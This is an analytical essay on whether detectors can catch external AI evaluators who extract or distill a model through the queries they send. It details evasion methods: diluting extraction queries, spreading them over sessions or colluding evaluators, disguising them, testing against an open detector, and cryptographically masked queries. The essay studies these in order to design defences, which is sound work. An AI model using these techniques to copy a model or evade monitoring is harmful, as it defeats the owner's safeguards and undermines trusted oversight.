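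Making the owner pay for false alarms could discourage it from causing them. If the arbiter finds that the queries were an ordinary test, the owner would pay for the arbiter and the rerun. If the arbiter finds extraction, the evaluator would pay. The public log could also record how each evaluation ended, so that outsiders would notice an owner whose evaluators keep triggering alarms that arbiters reject.

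Evaluators usually work under a safe harbour, an agreement that protects them from penalties for breaking the ordinary terms of use. A finding of extraction should end that protection, but an alarm alone shouldn't, or the owner could use the detector to threaten an honest evaluator. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a badly designed legal requirement for external evaluation could reverse the balance of power and leave the model less secure. If the law obliged an owner to accept an evaluator, the owner could no longer withdraw, so it would need the right to withhold transcripts until the arbiter had ruled.

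## How an evaluator could avoid detection, and at what cost

An evaluator may be able to copy a model without disguising anything, by running the agreed test, receiving the transcripts and later training another model on them. A detector that reads the queries would find no sign of copying, because they are the queries the test requires. An evaluator that wants more than the test provides has to send extra queries or choose queries for their training value. It can try to hide these among legitimate queries, spread them over several sessions or pick ones that look ordinary, but each method usually requires more queries or produces a worse copy.

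### Training on an honest test

How much a student model learns from an honest test depends on what it already knows. Khilar fine-tuned small models on question-and-answer pairs to measure how much distillation campaigns of different sizes improved them. Qwen2.5-0.5B, which could already do school mathematics, gained 9.8 percentage points from 100 questions and nothing more from 900. Khilar attributes this to learning the answer format. SmolLM2-360M initially solved only 3.5 percent of the GSM8K problems, and gained 7.5 points from 1,000 questions and 15.9 from 10,000. Qwen's gain would hardly hurt a model owner, since 100 answers from almost any competent model would probably produce the same improvement. SmolLM2's gain is a real transfer of ability, and a large benchmark has enough questions to produce it.

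The owner can only prevent this by limiting what the enclave releases, for example by releasing summaries of the model's reasoning instead of the full text. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's defences, gives the company's own figures. A student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, compared with 71.8 percent when trained on summarised reasoning. Without the student's score before training, it is hard to tell how much the summaries still taught it.

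An evaluator looking for deceptive reasoning needs the full text of the transcripts. Its staff could read them on a screen connected to the enclave and take away only the grades they assign. That would be slow. Someone could also photograph the screen, but could not easily collect thousands of transcripts that way.

The owner could also look for evidence of copying after the evaluation. Diao and colleagues describe research on watermarks, which are faint statistical patterns in a model's text. A student model trained on watermarked text picks up traces of the pattern, even if only a small part of its training data was watermarked. These traces could support a lawsuit if the owner can query the suspected copy. But most watermarks slightly change the model's answers, so both sides would have to agree that the change is acceptable for the test.

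### Hiding extraction queries among honest ones

Diluting extraction queries weakens the signal in each window. Liu and colleagues tested this by mixing attack queries into windows of 1,500 queries at several rates. The table gives the MMD detector's average, lowest and highest results across the fourteen pairs of attacker and honest queries.

| Share of attack queries | Average detection rate | Range across pairs |
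|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59.0% | 4–100% |
| 10% | 93.7% | 51–100% |
| 25% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 100% | 100% |

Detection rates varied widely around these averages. At a 5 percent share of attack queries, the detector caught every window in which those queries used a template, but only 4 percent of windows in which passages from Wikipedia were hidden among questions from SQuAD or BoolQ. The questions in both datasets are about Wikipedia articles, so their embeddings are similar to those of the passages. An evaluator's extra queries would probably be on the same subject as its test, so the low end of the range is more relevant than the average.

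Small windows make dilution much easier. Liu and colleagues compared window sizes on five of the pairs. When the window grew from 100 to 1,500 queries, detection rose from 1.2 to 74.4 percent at a 5 percent share, and from 4.8 to 93.6 percent at a 10 percent share. Lowering the threshold from the 95th to the 90th percentile of honest scores raised detection at a 5 percent share from 74.4 to 83.6 percent, but it also raised false alarms from zero to 1.6 percent.

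A copier that dilutes its useful queries to 5 percent of the total must send 19 honest queries for every useful one. In Khilar's experiments, SmolLM2-360M gained 10.4 points from 3,000 mathematics questions, but 2.8 points less when half of them were replaced with ordinary chat messages, from which it learned nothing about mathematics.

A copier who can wait may still gain more by diluting the campaign. Under a strict rule for raising alarms, one of Khilar's detectors flagged the undiluted campaign in week 3, when the student had gained 12.7 points, and the half-diluted one in week 15, when the student had gained 15.5. On later data that Khilar had held back, the detector usually didn't flag the diluted campaign within 16 weeks.

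An ordinary customer who tries to extract a model has to pay for the honest queries that hide the extraction queries. An evaluator sends honest queries anyway, because they make up the test. Mixing extraction queries in with them has a downside for the evaluator only if the contract limits how many queries it can send.

### How many queries a large test can hide

The derivation below addresses what happens in tests much larger than 1,500 queries, a question raised by the window-size results. It is not from Liu and colleagues, and nobody seems to have tested it on real evaluations.

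Suppose a window has $n$ queries, of which $h$ are for extraction, so that their share is $\rho=h/n$. Let $P$ be the distribution of honest queries and $A$ that of extraction queries. If the reference set is clean, the mixture formula gives

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(\text{reference},\text{window})=\rho^2D,\qquad D=\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,A).$$

Halving the share therefore cuts the signal to a quarter. The detector has to distinguish this signal from the chance differences between honest batches. Each of the averages that MMD compares typically misses its true value by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt n$. Squaring this gives noise of about $c/n$ for some constant $c$. The threshold is a percentile of that noise, so it shrinks at the same rate. The ratio of signal to noise is

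$$\frac{\rho^2D}{c/n}=\frac{D}{c}\cdot\frac{h^2}{n}.$$

For a given kind of extraction query, the odds of detection then depend only on $h^2/n$. An evaluator who keeps $h^2/n$ constant runs the same risk in a test of any size, so the number of queries it can hide grows as $\sqrt n$. (Extraction queries also add a little noise of their own, proportional to $\rho/\sqrt n$. When $h^2/n$ is constant, this too shrinks as $1/n$.)

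The four window-size results fit this pattern:

| Window | Extraction queries | $h^2/n$ | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0.25 | 1.2% |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 4.8% |
| 1,500 | 75 | 3.75 | 74.4% |
| 1,500 | 150 | 15 | 93.6% |

Detection rises with $h^2/n$, as expected, but this is only a weak check because no two rows with different window sizes have the same value of $h^2/n$.

If the detector catches 75 extraction queries in a test of 1,500 about three times in four, it catches about 750 in a test of 150,000 equally often. With a test a hundred times larger, the evaluator can include only ten times as many extraction queries at the same risk of detection, and their share falls from 5 percent to 0.5 percent. At that risk, the evaluator would need a test of about 267,000 queries to include 1,000 extraction queries, the number of training examples in *s1*.

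The square-root estimate assumes that the detector judges the whole test as one window and has honest reference batches of the same size. It also assumes that queries are independent and that extraction queries don't become more like honest ones as their number grows. The most doubtful assumption is that the honest part of the test comes from the same source as the reference set. Honest tests differ from each other, and those differences don't shrink as tests get longer. If the threshold has to allow for differences as large as those a 5 percent share of extraction queries would cause, the evaluator can use about 5 percent of a test of any size for extraction without being detected, or 7,500 queries in 150,000. The square-root estimate is therefore closer to a best case for the owner.

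Steganography, or hiding messages in ordinary-looking pictures or text, has a similar law. According to *Information Forensics and Security* (2023), someone who hides data in $n$ pictures has to keep the total proportional to $\sqrt n$ to avoid almost certain detection. *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021) gives an example in which four times as much cover material hides only twice as many bits at the same risk. The laws are similar because an observer in either case has to decide whether a large sample is slightly different from normal. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) traces a matching law for hidden radio messages to the same statistics.

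The law has exceptions. In some models, the hidden message can grow in proportion to $n$ (*Reliable Deniable Communication*, 2013). One exception depends on the sender being able to write the cover material (*Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer*). An evaluator writes its whole test, so it may be closer to this exception than a copier who hides among other people's queries.

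Khilar's own square-root law shows why this matters. Suppose a share $p$ of honest queries would be useful to a copier anyway. Even if the monitor knows which accounts to watch and has a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$, a copier can add about

$$\sqrt{2p(1-p)\,n\ln(1/\alpha)}$$

useful queries before detection becomes likely. In Khilar's chat data, 1.48 percent of messages were about mathematics. Over twelve weeks of 1,640 queries each, the formula allows about 51 extra mathematics questions with $\alpha$ at 1 percent, on top of the 290 or so that ordinary users would send. Now take a test of 1,500 questions, half of them about hacking. The formula allows about 59 extra hacking questions, but the honest test already contains 750. The detector limits the smaller number.

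### Spreading queries over sessions and evaluators

If the detector keeps no data between sessions, an evaluator can hide a few queries in each. In 100 sessions of 1,500 queries, it could hide 19 per session, or 1,900 in total. Each session would have $h^2/n$ of about 0.25, for which the table gives a detection rate of 1.2 percent. The chance of at least one alarm over the 100 sessions would be about 70 percent. With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per session, an honest evaluator would have a 63 percent chance of triggering one, so an alarm would hardly distinguish the two.

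Averaging the saved scores from each session is better than keeping nothing between sessions, but worse than pooling the queries, because an average leaves out the similarities between queries in different sessions. Averaging 100 independent scores reduces the noise by a factor of ten, whereas a single window of 150,000 queries reduces it by a factor of a hundred. At the three-in-four odds, the evaluator could hide about 2,400 queries under averaging and 750 under pooling.

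The enclave could pool sessions without keeping the queries. With the approximate version of MMD, it would only have to save a running average, a list of about 2,000 numbers, and update it after each session. Anyone who got hold of that list could still learn the general subject of the tests, though probably not the individual questions. The detector would also have to check each session separately, or it could miss a short burst of extraction queries.

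Diao and colleagues point out that detectors which judge each account separately fail against a copier with many accounts. Cooperating evaluators could similarly split queries among themselves. Fraudulent API accounts are easy to replace, but each evaluator needs its own contract with the owner and has to trust its partners, any of whom could expose the scheme.

To catch such a group, someone would have to compare the evaluators' queries. Khilar built a detector that looks for accounts whose queries differ from normal in the same direction, however small the difference. On later, held-back data, it caught half-diluted campaigns of fifty accounts in 50 to 57 percent of weeks, while two related detectors caught none. Smaller groups are harder to detect. The detector flagged honest GSM8K tests every week when they came from ten accounts, but in only 34 percent of weeks when they came from three.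 A few cooperating evaluators might therefore escape detection. Comparing queries would also require the evaluators' enclaves to share information about secret questions, which honest evaluators would have good reason to refuse.

Timing analysis wouldn't help much to detect evaluators either. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) links API accounts by looking for signs that the same program takes turns using them. A copier can avoid this by giving each worker its own account, but when the accounts have tight quotas, that can cut its speed to 55 to 61 percent of what it was. Separate evaluators already have separate access and run their tests on different days, so they would avoid detection without the slowdown.

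### Choosing queries that look ordinary

Extraction queries that resemble the reference set reduce $D$, so the evaluator can hide more of them. Liu and colleagues tried this with an attack that uses Wikipedia passages to copy a film review classifier. One variant penalised passages that would raise the MMD, and another selected passages close to the honest queries.

| Attack | Detection rate at a 5% share | Copy's accuracy | Copy's agreement with the original |
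|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84% | 76.4% | 78.3% |
| With an MMD penalty | 70% | 67.4% | 70.1% |
| Close to honest queries | 78% | 67.1% | 70.9% |

The detector still caught all three attacks every time at shares of 10 percent or more.

The loss of accuracy is larger than it looks, because the classifier only has to tell positive reviews from negative ones and guessing would get about half of them right. The original copy beat guessing by 26 points and the penalised copy by 17, so the disguise removed about a third of the copy's advantage over guessing.

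The fall in detection from 84 to 70 percent is less certain. If each rate comes from 50 windows, as in the main experiment, the difference is seven windows. That could easily be chance, particularly since detection of the original attack averaged 94.7 percent over the main experiment's three random seeds. Liu and colleagues also say that a stronger attacker could choose from a larger pool of queries or paraphrase them.

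Khilar found that evading detection reduced the student's gains more on chat traffic. A campaign of real users' messages, half of them about mathematics, evaded every detector, but the student gained 2.2 points instead of 10.4. Khilar then had a language model rewrite mathematics problems in the style of real users. The best selection of these rewrites also evaded every detector, and the student gained 4.4 points. Only 7.9 percent of the rewrites passed as something a user might have written, so the copier soon ran out of suitable prompts. These results come from one small student and one benchmark, and the gains made without detection equal 4 to 18 problems out of 400.

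An evaluator would probably have to give up less to avoid detection than Khilar's copiers did. The copiers struggled because chat users seldom ask the questions that were useful for training, but an evaluator is expected to ask such questions in a test of mathematics or hacking. In the extreme case, extraction queries have the same distribution as those of an honest evaluator, and no detector of this kind can tell them apart.

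### Open or secret detectors

An evaluator who can read the whole detector can quickly test extraction queries on a copy of it before the real test. If each random selection of queries has a three-in-four chance of triggering an alarm, there is a 94 percent chance that at least one of ten independent selections passes. Testing all ten takes 13 seconds, at 1.3 seconds per window. The enclave will draw new reference batches for the real test, so a selection that barely passed might still fail, but the average over twenty batches varies little.

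For an ordinary API, the obvious way to make evasion harder is to keep the detector secret. Anthropic, for example, mentions its behavioural fingerprinting systems without explaining how they work. In an enclave, however, secrecy would make it harder for the evaluator to spot a rigged reference set. It would also stop an honest evaluator from checking beforehand whether its template sets off a false alarm.

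Hiding only the reference set may not help the owner much. One of Khilar's simulated attackers knew the detector's formula but had to estimate normal traffic from its own sample of messages. It cut detection from 80 to 31 percent of weeks by choosing the order of its prompts, without any dilution. The attacker was helped by having a sample from the same chat log as the monitored traffic, but an evaluator could probably use public benchmarks to assemble a fair substitute for a collection of old tests.

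A random choice inside the enclave might be a better source of unpredictability. The parties could approve several encoders, each with its own threshold, and let the enclave pick one after the evaluator has committed to its queries. Both sides could read all the code, but neither would know which encoder the enclave would use. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, five encoders detected between 52 and 72 percent of windows with a 5 percent share. A careful evaluator would try to pass with all the approved encoders, which should be harder than passing with one. This method doesn't work for agent tests, where the prompts don't exist in advance.

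On balance, open detector code seems better than secret code. Open code makes evasion easier, but the extraction queries an evaluator can get past the detector are usually few compared with the honest queries whose answers it may receive anyway. Secret code would offer limited protection against the smaller loss from evasion, and it would give the owner a way to learn about the test.

### Capping the number of queries

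A cap on total queries limits both losses. With a cap of 1,500, the evaluator can receive at most 1,500 answers, of which about 75 could come from hidden extraction queries at the three-in-four odds. Raising the cap to 150,000 allows 100 times as many answers in total but only ten times as many from hidden queries, or about 750. The parties should therefore set the cap by how many answers the owner can tolerate releasing, and use the detector to check what those answers are about.

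The cap has to cover all sessions of an evaluation, and it should count tokens as well as queries, because one long query can contain dozens of questions. If several evaluators might share their answers, the owner also has to consider their combined total.

Capping the number of questions need not make the test much worse. With 1,500 questions, the standard error of a pass rate is at most 1.3 percentage points, which is probably good enough for most purposes. A hundred times as many questions would reduce it to 0.13 points, but would also let the evaluator hide ten times as many extraction queries.

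Tests for rare failures need more queries. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers, an evaluator has to collect about 30,000 answers. But it needs to read only the failures. If a program in the enclave can recognise them, the owner can set a high cap on queries and a low cap on released transcripts.

Limiting the number of transcripts released also makes hidden queries less useful. If 75 of the 1,500 queries in a test are extraction queries and the enclave releases 50 transcripts at random, the evaluator will get answers to two or three of the 75 on average. The enclave has to draw the sample itself, after the test ends, so that the evaluator can't influence which transcripts are released.

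## Mathematical limits on detecting extraction from queries

The evasion experiments set particular attacks against particular detectors, so a much better detector might still catch every copier. For some kinds of model, cryptography suggests otherwise. If a widely used assumption holds, an extractor can write queries that look random to every efficient program and still learn from the answers how the model works. (An efficient program is one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of its input.)

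### Random examples and chosen queries

Suppose a model takes $n$ yes-or-no features, written as a string $x$ of $n$ bits, and returns one bit $f(x)$. In learning from random examples, or PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, a copier gets pairs $(x, f(x))$ for inputs it did not choose and must produce a copy that is very likely to be right on nearly all further inputs. In learning from chosen queries, the copier picks the inputs itself.

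Choosing the queries can make a model much easier to copy. A decision tree, for example, checks one feature at a time and follows a branch for each answer until it reaches a result. A known algorithm efficiently copies decision trees of polynomial size (at most a fixed power of $n$) from chosen queries, but no efficient algorithm is known that does so from uniformly random examples. Canetti and Karchmer (2021), in *Covert Learning*, write that finding one would be a massive breakthrough. A copier who needs chosen queries has to send queries that aren't random, and a detector can look for those.

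Canetti and Karchmer looked for a way to hide the choice. They imagine a biologist whose experiments anyone can watch, and who wants to be the only one to learn from them which molecules bind to a protein. A drug company that hires an outside laboratory has much the same problem. Their definition of covert learning has two conditions:

- **Accuracy.** With high probability, the learner ends up with a copy whose error is close to the lowest that its chosen class of rules allows.
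- **Privacy.** An efficient program that gets only random examples, and doesn't know what the learner is looking for, can forge a record of queries and answers that no efficient observer can tell from the real one.

Under the privacy condition, an observer who watches everything learns no more than it could from random examples, so it can't learn the model if random examples are not enough.

### Parity with noise

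The disguise relies on parity functions. A parity function returns 1 if the input has an odd number of 1s in certain positions, and 0 otherwise. If the string $k$ has 1s in those positions and 0s elsewhere, the function is $f(x)=\langle k,x\rangle$, the sum of the products $k_ix_i$ modulo 2.

Each answer is a linear equation in the bits of $k$, so $n$ independent answers reveal $k$ by ordinary elimination, as in the attack on logistic regression. Elimination works by adding equations together, which causes trouble if some answers are wrong. If each is wrong with probability $\mu$, the sum of $j$ of them is wrong with probability

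$$\tfrac12\left(1-(1-2\mu)^j\right).$$

With $\mu=1/8$, a sum of ten equations is wrong 47 percent of the time, which is barely better than a coin toss.

The learning-parity-with-noise assumption (LPN) makes this difficulty precise. Let $A$ be a random table of bits with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, $s$ a secret string, and $e$ a string of random errors. The assumption is that no efficient program can tell

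$$b = As\oplus e$$

from a string of random bits, even when it knows $A$. ($\oplus$ adds bit by bit, with $1\oplus1=0$.) The decision-tree result needs a stronger, subexponential version. For a constant error rate, finding $s$ must take time $2^{\omega(\sqrt n)}$, which means that it eventually outgrows $2^{c\sqrt n}$ for every constant $c$.

The problem is easy when the copier can choose its queries. It can send a string with a single 1 to test whether that position counts, repeat the query a few times and take the majority answer. But even a crude detector would notice a client sending such strings.

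### Hiding a question among random queries

Canetti and Karchmer therefore mask each question. The learner first sends $n$ random queries, the columns of a table $X$. It then draws a secret string $s$ that selects some of them, adds the selected queries together, flips a few random bits ($e$) and adds the real question $q$:

$$\hat q = Xs\oplus e\oplus q.$$

Take a model with six input bits that computes the parity of bits 1 and 4. The learner sends three random queries, A, B and C, and two masked ones:

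| Query | Model's answer | What only the learner knows |
|---|---|---|
| 110010 | 1 | Random query A |
| 011101 | 1 | Random query B |
| 101110 | 0 | Random query C |
| 101001 | 1 | A ⊕ B with bit 5 flipped, plus the question 000100 ("does bit 4 count?") |
| 101011 | 1 | B ⊕ C with bit 3 flipped, plus the question 010000 ("does bit 2 count?") |

To decode the first masked query, the learner adds the model's answer to the answers for A and B: $1\oplus1\oplus1=1$, so bit 4 counts. For the second, it adds the model's answer to the answers for B and C: $1\oplus1\oplus0=0$, so bit 2 doesn't count. The model answered 1 to both masked queries, and the learner needs its secret to know that the two answers mean different things.

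An observer could try every combination in an example this small. With many more bits, finding the combination means solving noisy parity equations for $s$. The flipped bits prevent the observer from solving them by elimination, but they can also make the learner decode the wrong answer, as flipping bit 1 or bit 4 would have done here.

The disguise therefore requires many extra queries. In the full construction, the model's answers are noisy too, and Canetti and Karchmer prove only that a decoded answer is right with probability above 0.501. For large $n$, their terms work out to a probability of about 0.509. At that rate, the learner would have to repeat a question about 16,000 times to be 99 percent sure of one bit.

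For decision trees, the masked queries are those of an older algorithm by Goldreich and Levin, which approximates the model by a weighted sum of parities and finds the parities with the largest weights. No single answer can be decoded reliably, but the answers together show which parities these are. The copy's error is at most four times that of the best small tree, plus a margin the learner chooses. If the model is a small tree, the error is at most that margin. The number of queries is polynomial in $n$ but enormous. With 100 features and a smallest weight of 0.1, one factor in that number is above 4 billion, about thirty times the number of queries in the largest distillation campaign that Anthropic has reported.

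Masked queries also hide what kind of rule the learner is looking for, so an honest evaluator could in principle use them to test such a model through an ordinary API without revealing the purpose of the test. Canetti and Karchmer add a version for observers who tamper with the answers. The learner mixes in queries whose answers it already has, and an observer who can't tell which these are will eventually alter one and expose the tampering. An owner who quietly degraded the answers given to suspected copiers would risk being caught the same way.

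### When a detector would give provable security

Two years later, Karchmer (2023) applied these ideas to detectors in general in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*. An observational defence is, roughly, anything that tries to detect extraction by analysing the distribution of a client's queries. Such a defence is *complete* if benign clients can interact freely with the model. It is *sound* if it catches adversarial clients and prevents them from reverse-engineering the model. Either property is easy to achieve alone, by serving everyone or by refusing everyone.

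Karchmer shows that a defence with both properties can give provable security if learning the model from random examples is hard. If honest clients send random inputs and the detector accepts only clients whose queries are effectively random, then any client it accepts has received only random examples. A client that could rebuild the model from those examples would have an efficient way to learn it from random examples, which contradicts the assumption that this is hard.

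The phrase "as good as random" is the weak point, because the detector can only check whether the queries look random to it. Masked queries pass that check, but they are much more useful than random ones to the person who holds the secret.

### The impossibility theorem

Karchmer proved that, if the subexponential learning parity with noise (LPN) assumption holds, no efficient observational defence that satisfies a basic form of completeness can be sound for a model computable by a polynomial-size decision tree.

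A simplified argument shows why. Let $f$ be the share of honest clients with random queries that the detector flags, and $d$ the share of covert learners that it flags. If $d$ were noticeably larger than $f$, the detector could efficiently distinguish masked queries from random ones, which LPN rules out. So $d$ and $f$ are practically equal. They then cancel in the earlier formula for the share of alarms that are correct, leaving only the share of evaluators who cheat, so an alarm gives the owner no evidence that a particular evaluator is cheating.

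Running the detector in an enclave or using a large language model as the detector doesn't avoid these limits, because the detector is still an efficient program that reads queries. In an enclave it could also read the model's answers and weights, but Canetti and Karchmer's privacy condition already covers an observer who sees every answer, and in their decision-tree result the observer may even choose the model. Internal activations give the detector no new information, since anyone with the weights and the queries can compute them.

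Making the evaluator commit to its queries beforehand does not help either. Karchmer's attacks are non-adaptive, meaning the extractor can write every query before it sees the first answer. They are also black-box, meaning they work without any knowledge of the detector, so keeping its code or threshold secret gives no protection against them.

A cap on the number of queries is more promising. The theorem describes how the extractor's effort grows with $n$, and polynomial effort can still be impractically large. With a cap of 1,500 queries, the published constructions would run out of queries long before they recovered a useful model. Someone may find a covert attack that needs fewer queries, though, since the theorists were aiming for polynomial growth and had little reason to minimize the query count.

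### How safe the parity assumption is

Cryptographers have used LPN for decades, in schemes from public-key encryption to hashing. The classic attack, by Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, takes about $2^{O(n/\log n)}$ time and as many equations, according to *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (2026). Leaving constants aside, the exponent is about 750 for $n=10{,}000$. The theorem requires the exponent of the best possible attack to grow faster than $\sqrt n$, which is 100 for this $n$. The paper also gives a faster way to certify that a random system of equations has no good solution, but this is a different task from finding the secret.

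Very low noise is riskier because *Decoding Balanced Linear Codes With Preprocessing* (2025) describes an attack that works at error rates around $(\log n)^2/n$, after a long computation on a fixed set of equations. The decision-tree result instead uses a constant error rate and fresh random tables.

In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted another hardness assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, which concerned the logic problem 3-SAT. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the new algorithm doesn't speed up every problem in the class NP, because translating a problem into 3-SAT can add too many variables. This seems to be true of noisy parities. The obvious translation of $n$ long equations needs on the order of $n^2$ variables, which would make the algorithm slower than trying all $2^n$ secrets. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery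 is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports a quantum attack that Anthropic's AI found on two encryption standards. The attack concerns lattice problems rather than parities and is no immediate threat.

Neither result applies to LPN, but both are reasons not to treat its hardness as settled. The average-case hardness of LPN's lattice counterpart can be based on worst-case assumptions. *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) explains that whether the same is true of LPN is still a central open question.

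If LPN turned out to be easy, the theorem would lose its basis, but this would not help owners of noisy-parity models. A copier could learn those models from random examples, without disguising its queries, so even a perfect detector would not protect them.

### From decision trees to language models

The theorem doesn't apply directly to language models. A masked query looks like random bits, so it blends in only where honest queries also look like random bits. It would stand out among English questions about pathogens. Karchmer extends covert learning from uniform inputs to "concise" product distributions, in which each feature varies independently with its own probability. The extension covers only functions that depend on about $\log n$ of the $n$ features, or around ten out of a thousand. Ordinary text isn't a product distribution, because the words in a sentence depend on each other.

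Someone could perhaps hide the bits of a masked query in natural-looking prose, but to decode an answer, the learner also needs to use how the model's output depends on those bits. If the bits are encoded in the choice between "start" and "begin", a language model's answer will hardly depend on them.

Some evaluations come closer to the theorem's setting. Suppose an evaluator uses invented loan applications to test a language model for discrimination, and each application sets a hundred yes-or-no facts at random. An honest test then consists of random bit strings in a template. If the model's decisions follow something like a small decision tree, a covert learner with enough queries could recover the rule, and those queries would look exactly like the test.

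Karchmer's positive result does not cover distillation, because it depends on the model being hard to learn from random examples, and language models are not hard to distill from ordinary ones. The student in *s1* improved after training on a thousand ordinary questions with good answers. Canetti and Karchmer call covert learning trivial in such cases, because a learner who needs only random examples has no unusual queries to disguise. Even a perfect detector therefore gives no provable security against distillation, whether or not the LPN assumption holds.

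Khilar derives limits that do cover language models and need no cryptography. Suppose a share $\beta$ of honest evaluations are of a kind that a cheat can imitate exactly. A detector that catches the imitation with probability $d$ flags those honest tests just as often. Its false-alarm rate $f$ is therefore at least $\beta d$, which gives

$$d\le f/\beta.$$

If one honest test in five is of that kind and the parties accept a false alarm rate of 1 percent, the detector catches at most 5 percent of the imitators. This limit applies even to a detector with unlimited computing power, whereas the LPN theorem applies only to efficient detectors.

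An imperfect imitation only delays detection. Another of Khilar's results, restated for evaluations, is that the best sequential test needs about $\ln(1/f)/D$ evaluations on average, where $f$ is the false-alarm rate and $D$ measures how much the scores of cheating evaluations differ from those of honest ones. With $f$ at 1 percent and $D=0.1$, that is 46 evaluations, or nearly four years for an evaluator who returns every month.

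No published work seems to prove a version of Karchmer's theorem for language models, although later papers have developed related theory. *Covert Quantum Learning* (2025) extends the covert model to quantum data and includes a simple classical case in which a learner combines public random examples of a parity with a few private answers to coarse statistical questions. With the private answers alone, the learner would need exponentially many. An evaluator might likewise combine what it learns in the enclave with private access to a similar model, and the detector would see only part of the attack. *Model Privacy* (2025) offers a general framework for analysing model stealing and choosing defences.

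Another approach is to restrict which queries the evaluator can send. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) limits a fairness audit to "cross-group" queries from a fixed list and proves that finding a small set of them that identifies the model is NP-complete. This gives limited protection, because NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and an auditor who can send many queries doesn't need the smallest set. In one example, the audit reduced uncertainty about the model by 5.64 bits, enough to rule out about 98 percent of equally likely candidates.

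### Letting the enclave draw the questions

A covert learner depends on random numbers that it drew in private. Anyone who has $s$ and $e$ can remove the mask and read the hidden question. Karchmer's theorem covers detectors that have only the queries and answers, so it doesn't apply to one that also observes how the queries were generated. In their benchmark of extraction attacks, Liu and colleagues attribute the uneven performance of existing detectors to a similar cause, which is that the detectors have access to queries but not to the attacker's intent or training procedure.

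Nobody seems to have worked this idea out for evaluations, and although the theorem doesn't cover such a detector, that doesn't prove it would work. The simplest version would run the evaluator's question-writing program inside the enclave, with random numbers that the enclave supplies. But the evaluator could write $s$ into the program as a constant, or include a list of ready-made masked queries and label it test data. The owner can't read the program if the test is secret, and no detector can determine in general what an arbitrary program is for.

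A fixed public generator would be safer. In the loan test, the evaluator would supply only the wording of the hundred facts, and the enclave would toss a coin for each fact in each application. This would guarantee that the queries are random examples. If the model's rule is hard to learn from such examples, the evaluator can't recover it efficiently, and the parties don't need a detector.

The evaluator might still try to hide masked queries in the wording, for instance by supplying many templates with the facts already filled in. Limiting the text to 3,000 characters, or about 24,000 bits, leaves room for at most 240 queries of 100 bits each, far fewer than the attack needs.

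The random numbers also need protection. An evaluator that could restart the enclave a thousand times and keep the draw it liked best would gain about 10 bits of influence over the questions. To prevent this, each side could commit to a random number before the test, and the enclave could combine the two and allow only one draw per evaluation.

If the evaluator has to write its own questions, the enclave could ask only a random tenth of a larger pool. This would break the parity construction. With $n=100$, a typical mask combines ten random queries, and the learner needs the answers to all ten, but the sample would contain all ten only about once in ten billion times. The decision-tree attack would still work with a pool ten times as large, because it doesn't use the answers to the random queries and gathers weak evidence from many masked queries.

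Most questions about dangerous abilities come from human experts, and an enclave can't inspect how a person thought of a question. A language model in the enclave could write the questions from an agreed prompt, so that the evaluator didn't choose them individually, but its questions would probably be worse tests than an expert's. This wouldn't prevent distillation either, since a student model can also learn from the answers to randomly generated mathematics problems.
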